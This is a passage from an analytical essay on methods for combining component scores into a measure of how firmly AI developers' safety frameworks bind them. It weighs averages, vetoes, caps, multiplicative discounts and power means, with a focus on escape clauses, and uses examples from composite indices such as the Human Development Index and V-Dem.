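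A reader's preference between two policies can even reverse depending on how wide the exit is. Suppose one policy has strong safeguards and little outside verification, while another has weaker safeguards and more verification. If the exit is narrow, a reader may prefer the stronger safeguards, because the developer will probably have to keep them. If the exit is wide, the same reader may prefer verification, because it would at least show outsiders what the developer had stopped doing. No fixed set of weights can reproduce both choices. Rosendorff and Milner's argument favours exits, but it raises the same difficulty for averaging, because in their model the worth of a deep commitment depends on the penalty for escaping it.

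How serious this problem is depends on how much of the policy an exit clause covers. OpenAI's adjustment clause has little bearing on the value of publishing test results, so it is reasonable to add a score for publication to a score for that clause. The assumption fails more seriously when one clause covers the whole text, as in Policy A, or when an amendment power lets the developer remove any commitment. Adding up the parts in those cases means treating the other components as worth something even if the developer may drop them tomorrow. That is easy to accept when scoring a policy as guidance to staff, but much harder when the score is meant to measure how firmly a company has bound itself.

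## The case for a minimum or a veto

A developer has bound itself only if it can't release itself whenever it likes. Suppose a borrower promises to repay a loan but keeps the right to cancel the debt at any time. The lender learns what the borrower intends but can't enforce repayment. Contract lawyers call such a promise illusory. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point in *Leviathan* when he argued that a person bound only to himself isn't bound, because whoever imposes an obligation can also lift it.

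The argument against averaging is that a policy doesn't bind a developer who may set aside every requirement in it at will. Precise thresholds, strong safeguards and outside checks can't change that, because none of them removes that power. On this view, Policy A should score 0 for commitment strength, and its average of 0.60 measures something else, perhaps how carefully the developer has thought about the danger.

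The easiest premise to attack is that an escape clause releases the developer from its commitments. A company that waives a published promise may lose staff, customers or the patience of regulators, even if its policy permits the waiver. If the risk of those losses keeps the developer to its word, it is bound in practice. A supporter of the veto can reply that this pressure comes from outside the text, and that a written override probably reduces it, since the company can say that it followed its own policy.

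The argument also applies only to the commitments the escape clause covers, so it supports a score of 0 for the whole policy only if the clause covers all of them, as Policy A's does.

### Parts of a concept and signs of it

Averaging can hide the absence of a necessary part, as an example from social science shows. In *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, Goertz and Mahoney (2004) use the sociologist Theda Skocpol's definition of a social revolution, which requires class-based revolts from below, a rapid transformation of the state and a rapid transformation of the class structure. They score historical cases from 0 to 1 on each part and, because every part is necessary, give the whole the lowest of the three scores. Japan scores 1 for the state, 0.25 for the class structure and 0 for revolts, so it scores 0 overall. An average would give it 0.42, almost halfway to a social revolution, even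 though it lacks a part that the definition requires.

An average suits indicators, which are outward signs of something hidden. Goertz and Mahoney call averaging "fundamentally different" from a structure of necessary conditions. Goertz (2020), in *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, writes that a good definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, whereas indicators follow a "logic of redundancy". Several school tests of the same ability, for example, are redundant. If a pupil does badly on one, the others still reveal the ability, so averaging the scores is sensible.

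A grader who treats thresholds, safeguards and escape clauses as signs of how seriously a developer takes safety can average their scores, because a broad escape clause is then one bad sign among several. But if a policy needs every component to bind the developer, good scores on the others can't make up for a bad score on one.

Some concepts, however, work by family resemblance, where a case needs enough features from a list but no single feature is necessary. One study that Goertz and Mahoney discuss counts a country as a welfare state if it had adopted at least three of four classic programmes. They also see some merit in adding up Skocpol's scores, because she chose her negative cases for having come close to revolution. A grader therefore can't use their method to decide whether being bound has necessary parts, as a revolution does, or only requires enough features, as a welfare state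 does.

Only the premise about release can settle that, and it makes just one component necessary. A developer can bind itself to a promise that outsiders cannot check, so a policy can bind without verification. Safeguards are a harder case, since a developer that promised none would have bound itself to very little. The argument supports a special rule for exits much better than a rule that treats every component as essential.

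### Minimum, veto and cap

Graders who reject averaging can use a minimum, a veto or a cap, and the three are easy to confuse. As a formula, the minimum rule is:

score = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄)

Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* that agronomists have long used the same idea, called Liebig's law. The nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth, and adding more of the others doesn't help. Under this rule, Policy A scores 0 because of its exit. Policy B scores 0.5, the score of each of its three weakest components, and would still score 0.5 if its exit were perfect.

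If the grader instead vetoes any policy whose exit is rated 0, Policy A scores 0 and Policy B keeps its average of 0.575. If the grader caps such policies at 0.3, Policy A's score falls from its average of 0.60 to 0.3, and Policy B still keeps 0.575.

Policies A and B alone don't clearly show how these rules differ, so the table also includes a version of Policy B whose developer has withdrawn all outside checks.

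| Policy | Average | Minimum | Veto on the exit | Cap of 0.3 for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Policy B | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Policy B without outside checks | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The minimum gives the uncheckable version of Policy B the same score as Policy A, even though Policy B's developer still can't leave at will. A veto on the exit clause gives them different scores. A policy with a narrow exit and an average of only 0.2 would rank above Policy A under the veto but below it under a cap. Choosing a cap therefore means valuing a strong text with a free exit above a very weak text with no free exit.

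V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, combines an index with a veto. Goertz (2022), in *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, quotes its rule for electoral democracies. A country must score above 0.5 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy and also pass separate thresholds for multiparty elections and for free and fair elections. V-Dem's researchers left other requirements out of the veto so that strengths in one area could balance weaknesses in another. Goertz asks his students whether the two extra conditions amount to a criticism of the index, since an index that worked properly might not need them. The same question applies to a safety score with a veto. One answer is that no choice of weights lets a grader trade off most components freely and still treat one of them as essential.

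### When an average already works as a veto

A high enough pass mark can do part of the job. Suppose the exit has weight *w* and a text scores 0 on it. The other components can each reach at most 1, and their weights add up to 1 − *w*, so:

score ≤ 1 − *w*

If the exit clause carries a share *w* of the total weight, a policy that scores zero on that clause fails whenever the pass mark is above 1 − *w*, however good the rest of it is. With four equal weights, the mark must be above 0.75. If the exit clause carries 40% of the weight, a mark above 0.60 is enough. To fail such a policy with a pass mark of 0.5, a grader has to give the exit clause more than half the total weight.

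This hidden veto can fail when the exit scores only slightly above 0. A text whose exit scores *x* can reach a total of 1 − *w*(1 − *x*). At equal weights, an exit score of 0.1 allows a total of 0.775, so a text with an almost unrestricted exit could clear a pass mark of 0.76.

A pass mark above 0.75 also fails many policies for other reasons. It fails Policy B, which scores 0.575, and a policy that scores 0.7 on every component. With equal weights, it fails any policy with a zero on any component, which is also one of the problems with using the minimum. Scores on existing scorecards are far below the pass mark that a veto would need. SaferAI's criterion on halting development carries 3.25% of the total, so a zero there would be decisive only with a pass mark above 96.75%, and the best company scored 34%.

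### Ceilings in food hygiene and car safety

Restaurant inspectors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland use a rule that limits both the total and the worst single score. Under the Food Standards Agency's *Guidance on implementation and operation of the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (last updated in October 2024), they score a business from 0 (best) to 25 on its handling of food and the condition of its premises, and from 0 to 30 on its management. The public sees only a rating from 5 ("very good") down to 0.

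| Rating | Total of the three scores | Highest single score allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 to 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 35 to 40 | 15 |
| 1 | 45 to 50 | 20 |
| 0 | Above 50 | No limit |

In one of the Food Standards Agency's examples, a business scores 5, 5 and 20. Its total of 30 would earn a rating of 3, but the 20 is too high for a 3 or a 2, so the business gets a 1. Under the same table, a business with two perfect scores and a 25 would get a 0, although its total alone would also earn a 3. The worst score therefore caps the rating, and the cap tightens as that score rises until it is very close to a veto.

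This kind of graded ceiling addresses the complaint that a veto may put two nearly identical clauses on opposite sides of a cutoff. A grader of safety frameworks could allow any total when the escape clause scores 0.75 or more, and set a ceiling of 0.7 for a clause that scores 0.5, 0.5 for one that scores 0.25, and 0.3 for one that scores 0. A small difference between two clauses would then lower the ceiling by one step at most.

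Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars sold in Europe, awards a star rating only if a car reaches the minimum for that rating in every area of safety. Excellent protection for the driver therefore can't make up for poor protection of pedestrians.

Both schemes support the form of the rule more than its severity. The Food Standards Agency doesn't let local authorities rate a business on documents alone; an officer has to visit. Contaminated food found during an inspection is a direct cause of illness, whereas a waiver in a safety framework only permits something that the developer may never do.

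### Blocking a comparison

A veto can also apply when two texts are compared directly, without scoring either. ELECTRE, a family of methods for choosing among options on several criteria, works this way. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on a large enough weighted share of the criteria and is not worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

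Suppose a grader weights the four components equally, requires a policy to be better on at least 60% of the weight to outrank another, and sets the veto threshold at 0.5. Policy A is better than Policy B on three components, or 75% of the weight, but it scores 0.8 lower on the exit component, so the veto stops it from outranking Policy B. Policy B doesn't outrank Policy A either, because it is better on only 25% of the weight. ELECTRE therefore treats the two policies as incomparable, which some readers will consider more accurate than a ranking.

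Without the veto threshold, Policy A would outrank Policy B. It would also win if we counted the components on which each text is better. Decision theorists call that method non-compensatory because it ignores the size of the differences, but good scores can still outweigh a very bad one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues show this with invented data on ten countries. One country has the worst values on both environmental indicators, yet a count of pairwise wins ranks it sixth because it does well on the three social indicators. A grader who wants free exits to matter therefore has to check that a "non-compensatory" method includes a veto.

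The strictest methods of this kind look only at which criteria favour each option. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019), in *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, recall a result that the theorists Fishburn and Plott proved in the 1970s. Under mild assumptions, such a method can produce a complete and consistent ranking only by comparing options on the most important criterion and using the others to break ties. If exits were the most important criterion, a text with a very slightly narrower exit would beat one that was far better in every other respect, which few graders would want. A veto threshold avoids this because small differences don't trigger it.

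Greco and colleagues note that ELECTRE compares options in pairs and doesn't give each one a single value, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to publish a grade. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official index that uses it.

### Weak components and tied failures

The minimum rule has a serious fault, which the same ten countries illustrate. Country E beats country D on four of the five indicators, two of them by more than 0.4, and trails only on income, where it scores 0.43 to D's 0.54. The average ranks E second and D fifth, but the minimum ranks D third with 0.48 and E fourth with 0.43. Such reversals may not be common, since no country in the data moves more than two places between the two rules. But a developer could fairly object to ranking below a mediocre rival because of one modest weakness that has nothing to do with exits.

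The minimum needs no weights, but it also requires the components' scales to mean the same thing, because it treats 0.43 on one component as worse than 0.48 on another. Goertz makes a related point about King and Murray, who define poverty as falling below a threshold in any area of life and say this spares them from choosing weights. He thinks they are still weighting the areas.

Supporters of a veto can avoid the first problem by naming the exit as the only component that can fail a policy. They can also tie each exit to the commitments it covers. Each commitment then scores the lower of its own value and the narrowness of the exit that applies to it, and the grader averages the results. Policy A's exit covers everything, so its thresholds, safeguards and verification all fall to 0, as does its total. Policy B's three commitments stay at 0.5. If Policy A's exit covered only the safeguards,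 the policy would score (0.9 + 0 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.53. This version seems the most faithful to the argument about release, because it cancels only the commitments the developer can escape.

Ties among failing texts are a problem for both the minimum and the veto. Under a veto, Policy A gets the same score as a policy containing only an override, so its developer has less reason to improve the rest. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found such a tie under the minimum. A country that failed on the environment and one that failed on social needs both scored 0, which hid the difference between them.

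King and Murray, whom Goertz quotes, reply that being tortured and starving may be worse than being tortured, but nobody has to decide how much worse to call both conditions unacceptable. This is persuasive if the grader only wants to know whether a policy binds its author. It is less useful for comparing this year's policy with last year's when both have failed.

As a compromise, Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, report a range from the worst dimension's score to the average, and treat a wide range as a sign of imbalance. Policy A would get 0 to 0.60 and Policy B 0.5 to 0.575. Dropping failed texts from the list would be a mistake because, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn, it gives the worst performers a reason to fail on purpose to escape comparison.

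### A veto that some companies can pass

The most damaging objection is that almost every company can rewrite its own policy. If a power to amend counts as release at will, almost every safety framework scores 0. Hobbes would have accepted that result, and it is coherent to hold that only a law or a contract with someone else binds a company. But readers could not then use the score to distinguish a developer that must publish its changes from one that may make them quietly.

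The usual way out is to veto only unrestricted exits. A workable test could run as follows:

1. Does the clause let the developer avoid its commitments on safeguards, security or halting development? If it doesn't, no veto applies, and the grader scores it with the commitments it does affect.
2. Does the text itself state a trigger, require an independent decision-maker's consent, require notice or set a floor? Past good practice doesn't count, because the developer may abandon it.
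3. If the text contains none of these restrictions, the veto applies. If it contains at least one, the clause receives its ordinary value and counts in the average.

On the looser reading, OpenAI's leadership may accept any remaining risk. Its power to make final decisions then fails this test, because the framework places none of the four restrictions on that power.

OpenAI's best defence is the stricter reading, under which the clause isn't an exit and the answer to the first question rules out a veto. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that confirms this reading. It could also pass the test by promising to announce each decision that leadership makes without the Safety Advisory Group.

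Anthropic's power to amend its policy barely passes, because the company must publish changes by the day they take effect. This gives outsiders no time to object, but it lets them see when any commitment is removed.

A stricter test might require 30 days' advance notice. Anthropic's clause would then fail unless the grader accepted its board as independent, and OpenAI's power to amend the Preparedness Framework, which already fails the milder test, would fail this one too. The stricter test therefore brings back the original objection that nearly everyone scores 0. The milder test avoids this problem, but a developer can pass it with little effort.

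Even under the milder test, a veto on the leadership clause would cut OpenAI's total in SaferAI's 2025 ratings from 33% to 0 because of a disputed reading of one passage. A cap of 20% would still be a heavy penalty, but it would leave OpenAI slightly above the median of 18% if the other totals stayed the same. A cap is easier to defend than a veto when graders can't be sure how much an escape clause covers.

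## The case for multiplying

Multiplication is a middle position between averaging and a veto. If the escape clause scores 0, the whole policy scores 0, however good the rest is. But a slightly narrower clause raises the total slightly, so a grader doesn't have to decide at what point a clause becomes disqualifying.

A grader can multiply in two ways. One is to average the other components and multiply the result by the exit score, which works as a discount. The other is to take the geometric mean of all the components, which is based on their product. Both methods give Policy A a 0, but they rest on different ideas and would give different scores if its exit score were above 0.

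### Discounting a commitment by its exit

A lender with a claim to $100 and an 80% chance of getting it back might value the claim at $80. By the same reasoning, a commitment is worth its strength times the chance that the developer won't waive it. If the exit score stands for that chance, and the average of the other three components stands for strength, then:

score = *x*₄ × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) / 3

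Policy A scores 0.8 × 0 = 0, and Policy B scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

Under this formula, how much precise thresholds add to a developer's score depends on its exit score. If a developer raises its thresholds score by 0.3, its discounted score rises by 0.08 when its exit score is 0.8 and does not rise at all when its exit score is 0. The average of all four components rises by 0.075 in both cases.

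When escape clauses differ in scope, a grader can discount each commitment separately. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) does something similar in one variant of its Human Development Index, which rates countries on health, education and income. This variant multiplies each of the three scores by a factor that falls as inequality rises, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). Nepal's health score drops from 0.775 to 0.659, its education score from 0.534 to 0.320, and its overall score from 0.622 to 0.437. Another variant uses the same arithmetic as the discount above, multiplying the whole index by a single factor that falls as a country's carbon emissions and use of materials rise.

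UNDP doesn't present either factor as a probability. A grader of safety frameworks could likewise call the exit score an adjustment. The comparison with the lender would then no longer justify the formula, and the grader would have to make another judgement about the size of the discount. UNDP concedes that the ranking under its environmental variant is sensitive to the maximum levels it chooses for emissions and material use.

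### Can an exit score be a probability?

If each restriction earns a quarter of a point, an exit with a trigger and a notice requirement scores 0.5, but those two restrictions don't imply that the developer will keep its promise half the time. The mismatch is worse for Policy A. Read as a probability, its 0 means that the developer is certain to waive its commitments, though it may never do so. If the developer has a 70% chance of keeping them, Policy A scores 0.56. Policy B would score only 0.50 even if its developer were certain never to use its exit.

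The 0 is more reasonable if the grader reads the probability as the chance that the text binds the developer when the developer wants to escape it. A promise constrains a developer only when the developer would rather do something else. Suppose a safeguard falls due ten times. Nine times it is easy to apply, and the developer applies it. The tenth time it would delay a release, and the developer waives it. The developer has kept its promise 90% of the time, but the promise changed nothing, because the developer would have applied the safeguard those nine times anyway. For Policy A the chance is 0, if the grader ignores pressure from staff, customers and regulators, because the text always lets the chief executive waive the commitments.

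The values in between are harder to justify. A grader who gives Policy B's exit 0.8 on this reading has to believe that the emergency trigger, the public notice and the outside consent would stop the developer in four out of five attempts to use it. A count of past waivers isn't enough to estimate that figure, since it leaves out the times a developer wanted a waiver and the restrictions prevented it. The grader also has to choose a period, because a commitment with a 10% chance of being waived each year has only a 59% chance of lasting five years.

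The formula also assumes that strength and the chance of a waiver are independent, which they probably aren't. Demanding safeguards cost more, so a developer has more reason to waive them, while a developer with vague commitments may never need its exit. Policy B's 0.8 could therefore be an accurate estimate of the chance that its developer won't invoke the exit, yet a poor guide to how much protection the public will get.

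Finally, a waiver may leave something in place. If *q* is the chance that the commitment holds, *s* its strength and *r* the strength of what remains after a waiver, its expected strength is:

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Policy B keeps some protections even in an emergency. If those are worth 0.2, its score rises from 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. A grader who adds this term has to stop treating those protections as a restriction on the exit, to avoid counting them twice. The discount describes well how an exit affects a commitment, but a score of 0.8 on a coding sheet can't yet be read as an 80% probability.

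### The geometric mean and its floor

A geometric mean needs no probabilities. For four equally weighted components it is:

score = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄)^(1/4)

Policy A again scores 0, and Policy B scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/4), or about 0.56. The fourth root returns the result to the scale of the components. Without it, a policy that scored 0.8 on all four components would get 0.41 instead of 0.8.

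Under this rule, a 0 on any component makes the whole score 0, so the exit no longer gets special treatment. The version of Policy B without outside checks scores 0, as it does under the minimum rule. Under the discount it scores 0.27, which seems fairer to a developer that still can't abandon its commitments at will.

Many graders will hesitate to give a 0 that makes the whole total 0, and will set a floor, a lowest permitted score slightly above 0. The floor they choose then largely determines the result. The table shows Policy A's total for several exit scores. Policy B's totals stay at 0.56 and 0.40.

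| Policy A's exit score | Geometric mean | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a billion | 0.005 | Almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The fourth root explains the difference between the columns. Cutting the exit score by 90% cuts the discounted score by 90% but the geometric mean by only about 44%. Policy A overtakes Policy B on the geometric mean once its exit score reaches about 0.2, but it needs more than 0.5 under the discount. Under the quarter-point coding rule, a single restriction, such as a duty to announce waivers, would raise Policy A's exit score from 0 to 0.25 and its geometric mean from 0 to 0.60.

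A geometric mean with a generous floor still lets high scores offset a low one. A policy with an exit score of 0.1 and perfect scores on everything else ties with Policy B. If a grader multiplies scores to stop strong wording from offsetting an exit, but sets the floor at 0.1 because 0 seems harsh, much of that offsetting remains.

Official indices use such floors. Panebianco (2025), in *An Italian Gender Equality Index*, explains that the European Union's Gender Equality Index of 2013 ran from 1 to 100 to keep zeros out of its geometric means. On that scale, Policy A would score about 27 out of 100. UNDP sets a floor of 0.1% for the components of its Gender Inequality Index, which corresponds to the 0.15 in the table.

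The economist Sudhir Anand calls such replacements a fudge. UNDP used the 0.1% floor for countries with no women in parliament. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) asks why it didn't choose 0.01% or 0.001%, since a small enough replacement can bring the index as close to 0 as one likes. He argues that if a zero is a correct observation and the formula can't handle it, the formula should be dropped, and he would return to the arithmetic mean.

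Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that a zero that cancels everything is acceptable if it marks a situation so bad that nothing else matters. He gives the example of lifetime well-being, measured as years lived times the quality of each year. Extra years add nothing if consumption is too low to make life worth living, and consumption adds nothing for someone with no time to enjoy it. The remedy is to choose the zero point carefully and then accept that a zero cancels everything else.

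That advice suits safety frameworks well. A grader should give a 0 only to an escape clause that releases the developer from every commitment, as Policy A's does, and shouldn't raise that score just to avoid an awkward product. A narrower clause deserves a positive score because it leaves some commitments in force.

### From the average to the minimum

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the power means. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, define the power mean with exponent *p*, which for four components is:

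score = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + *x*₃^*p* + *x*₄^*p*) / 4)^(1/*p*)

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at 0, so the result there is defined as its limit, the geometric mean. As the exponent falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest component score. The next table compares Policy B with Policy A when A's exit scores 0.1.

| Exponent | Rule | Policy A, exit at 0.1 | Policy B |
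|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | Between the two | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The exponent controls how quickly compensation becomes more expensive as a component gets weaker. With equal weights, a small gain in a weak component is worth as much as a gain in a strong one that is larger by a factor of:

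(strong score / weak score)^(1 − *p*)

Policy A scores 0.9 on thresholds, nine times its 0.1 on the exit. With an exponent of 1, a small gain in the exit score raises the overall score as much as an equal gain in the thresholds score. With an exponent of 0, it raises the overall score nine times as much, and with −1, 81 times as much. Weights alone can't do this, because they fix the ratio between the two effects whatever the scores are.

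An exponent between 0 and 1 penalises a weak exit without letting a zero cancel the whole score. With an exponent of 0.5, Policy A with a completely free exit would score 0.45, well below Policy B. With an exponent of 0 or below, a single zero brings the total to 0. The geometric mean has an exponent of 0, so it is the mildest rule in the family under which a free exit cancels the score.

Mariani and colleagues also point out that a power mean is an ordinary average of transformed scores, so it has the same weakness on the transformed scale. For the geometric mean, the transformation is the logarithm, which stretches the bottom of the scale so that low scores count for more, but the grader is still adding up the parts. Using country data for 2019, they found that the geometric mean gave rankings closest, on the whole, to those from other exponents. That makes it a sensible default for someone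 with no firm view about compensation, but people worried about escape clauses usually have one.

### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index converts life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income per head into scores from 0 to 1. Until 2010, UNDP combined these scores with an arithmetic mean, so a gain in one fully made up for an equal loss in another. That year it switched to a geometric mean, and the resulting dispute shows what can happen near the bottom of a multiplicative scale.

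Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic ought to care more about improving health than it did before, but under an arithmetic mean an extra year of life counts the same whether health is good or terrible. A geometric mean gives more weight to whatever a country lacks.

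In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score under the new formula unchanged if its life expectancy fell by one year. This amount, the formula's implied value of a year of life, was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was over 17,000 times the lowest, though average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a person and cut life expectancy by a year would raise its score. The switch to a geometric mean had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

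Zimbabwe's figure was extreme because its income was near the bottom of the scale. Anand gives its income per head as $176, barely above the $163 that UNDP had set as the zero point, so its income score was about 0.01. When one factor is that small, a few cents of extra income can raise the product by the same proportion as a large improvement in health. Anand also cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country through health alone.

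Rodríguez replied that the ratio didn't measure the value of life. He said the index measures capabilities, the conditions people have for leading lives they value. Income adds a great deal to those capabilities in a poor country and almost nothing in a rich one, so any comparison between income and health will look extreme. Ravallion answered in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that Rodríguez couldn't dismiss the new trade-offs as irrelevant while rejecting the old formula for its trade-offs. He agreed that full compensation had been a flaw, but said that the economist Satya Chakravarty's generalisation of the old index would have limited compensation with less objectionable results.

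Ravallion's argument is stronger, because anyone who chooses a formula to limit how far a high score can make up for a low one is also setting the tradeoffs between dimensions, and ought to check them. UNDP has still kept the geometric mean, and it justifies the zero points in its 2025 notes. The zero point for health is a life expectancy of 20 years, because no country in the twentieth century fell below that.

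Anand's main objection was moral. Under the new index, an extra year of life counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one, and he thinks it should count equally everywhere. Fleurbaey answers that a year lived in poverty adds less to a country's well-being, but that we can still give that year more weight if we give priority to the worst off. He thinks it is a mistake to treat national scores as a ranking of priorities.

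The moral objection, that a year of life has a claim to equal value wherever someone lives it, has little force against a score for safety frameworks. The value of a promise to test models plausibly does depend on how easily the developer can drop it. Ravallion's objection is more serious. If a developer raised its exit score from 0.01 to 0.02, it could cut its safeguards score from 0.8 to 0.4 and keep the same geometric mean. Under the discount, it could halve its thresholds and verification scores as well. That trade is right if the exit scores are true probabilities, because the promises have become twice as likely to hold, but it makes no sense if they are points on a coding sheet, where nobody can reliably tell 0.01 from 0.02. Scoring in quarter-point steps rules out such tiny improvements but produces the jump from 0 to 0.60 described above.

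### Mixing the rules

V-Dem's classification of democracies, whose veto came up earlier, rests on an electoral democracy index that still has an additive and a multiplicative part, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026). The additive part is a weighted average of five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote, and freedom of expression. The multiplicative part is the product of the same five, and V-Dem averages the two parts to get the index.

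V-Dem's researchers saw good arguments for both multiplying and adding. The case for multiplying is that the components depend on one another, since letting most people vote means little if officials invent the results. The researchers preferred a product to the minimum because a product uses information from every component. The case for adding is that progress on one component can be real even while another is missing. If a dictatorship lifts censorship before it holds its first election, it has changed, but a product would stay at 0.

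The two halves also distinguish between different countries, since averaging separates those near the bottom and multiplying separates those near the top. In the 1900 to 2017 data that V-Dem's researchers used, countries with a product of 0 had averages as high as 0.77, while countries with averages above 0.80 had products ranging from 0.16 to 0.90.

With equal weights, V-Dem's rule gives Policy A (0.60 + 0) / 2 = 0.30 and Policy B (0.575 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.34. Policy B's lead is small because V-Dem takes no root of the product. If the rule used a geometric mean instead of the product, Policy B would score 0.57 and Policy A would stay at 0.30. Either way, a policy with an unrestricted escape clause scores half its average, which is at most 0.375. This works much like a cap, except that improving the rest of the text still raises the score. The rule also gives some credit to commitments the developer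 may drop at will, and a strict reader will think Policy A should score 0.

Graders can also use different rules at different levels of an index. Panebianco writes that the 2025 version of the European gender index takes arithmetic means of individual indicators but geometric means of the broader groups. A grader of safety frameworks could average several criteria for verification, where one kind of check can partly replace another, and multiply only when combining the verification score with the score for the escape clause.

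Another compromise starts from the average and subtracts a penalty for uneven scores. Mazziotta and Pareto (2017), in *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, describe the version that Italy's statistical institute uses to measure well-being in the country's regions:

score = mean − variance / mean

On a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty lowers Policy A's score by 0.21 to 0.39 and Policy B's by 0.03 to 0.55. But Mazziotta and Pareto first convert every indicator to a scale running from about 70 to 130, which makes the penalty much milder. Policy A then scores 101.8 and Policy B 103.9, equivalent to 0.53 and 0.57 on the original scale. As with the geometric mean, the result depends heavily on where the scale begins.

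The penalty separates texts that a minimum would leave tied. When Mazziotta and Pareto compared 30 countries, Greece, Portugal and Mexico all scored 0 under the minimum, but 85.8, 81.8 and 68.1 under the penalised average. Its weakness for grading safety frameworks is that it penalises unevenness regardless of which score is low. If Policy A's developer tightened the escape clause enough to score 0.7 and abolished all outside checks, the policy would have the same four scores in a different order, and its total would not change.

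## The case against a single number

Policy A has better thresholds, safeguards and verification than Policy B, but Policy B has a narrower escape clause. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Neither policy dominates the other, so anyone who ranks them has to decide how much weight to give the escape clause relative to the other three components. Averaging the component scores puts Policy A first, while taking the minimum puts Policy B first, although both methods use the same eight scores. Opponents of aggregation conclude that the ranking comes from the scoring rule rather than the policy texts, and that graders should publish only the component scores.

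This argument doesn't undermine every ranking. Policy B would dominate a policy that scored 0.4 on all four components, and any rule that rewards higher scores would put Policy B first. But dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added. If scores on different criteria were unrelated and never tied, one of two policies would dominate the other in one comparison out of eight with four criteria, and in one out of 64 with seven. Dominance is probably more common in practice, because a careful developer tends to do well on many criteria. Even so, companies outside the five leading developers earned the best score on many of SaferAI's criteria, so none of those five dominates the whole field.

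Supporters of a veto can answer that Policy B ranks first because their rule reflects what it means to be bound. This works for a completely unrestricted exit that covers the whole text. But most real exits are partial, and a grader can't work out from the idea of being bound how much precision makes up for a slightly wider exit.

### Indices with too many moving parts

Ravallion, the World Bank economist who criticised the trade-offs in the Human Development Index, made a broader case against composite scores in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011). He calls an index a "mashup" if theory and established practice give its producer little guidance on what to include or how to weight it. Gross domestic product isn't a mashup, because market prices supply the weights and economists have worked out when those prices are misleading. *Newsweek*'s 2010 list of the world's best countries is a mashup.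 Finland came first, but Ravallion found that it would fall to 17th if health had all the weight, while China would rise from 66th to 13th if "economic dynamism" did. Without a clear idea of what makes a country "best", nobody can say which weights are right.

Whoever designs a commitment-strength score has to choose at least some of its components and weights without an established basis. Risk management in other industries offers some guidance on what to include, but nothing like a market price exists to set the weight of an escape clause.

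An index's weights can have large consequences even when other weights would give highly correlated results, so the correlations that producers of indices often cite are not enough to defend their weights. Ravallion shows this with the index the World Bank uses to allocate its cheapest loans, which gives extra weight to how well a country is governed. The index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, yet he estimated that the extra weight raised the allocations of 16 of the 77 countries by at least 20% and cut those of 15 others by at least 20%, because the allocation formula magnifies small differences in the index. A safety score could have similar effects if a regulator or an insurer attached consequences to a pass mark.

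A total is also a poor guide to improvement. Ravallion imagines a government that can give each district either cash or better public services. Some districts have low incomes and good services, and others the reverse. A combined poverty score could lead the government to send services to districts where they are already good. Similarly, Policy A's developer should restrict its escape clause and Policy B's developer should define its thresholds, but neither could learn this from totals of 0.60 and 0.575.

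### The value of a headline figure

The usual defence of a single score is that people pay attention to it and can follow it over time. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists both as advantages of composite scores, along with greater accountability. It also lists disadvantages, including the risk of disguising "serious failings in some dimensions" if the method isn't transparent.

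The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there, attracted attention. The Bank argued on the index's website that politicians and journalists easily understand a single ranking, which "therefore creates pressure to reform". A cabinet minister in a developing country told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to do something quickly about the country's low rank. The minister picked the key indicators, made a few simple changes to the law and improved the rank markedly. He admitted that the changes were unlikely to have much effect on the country's development.

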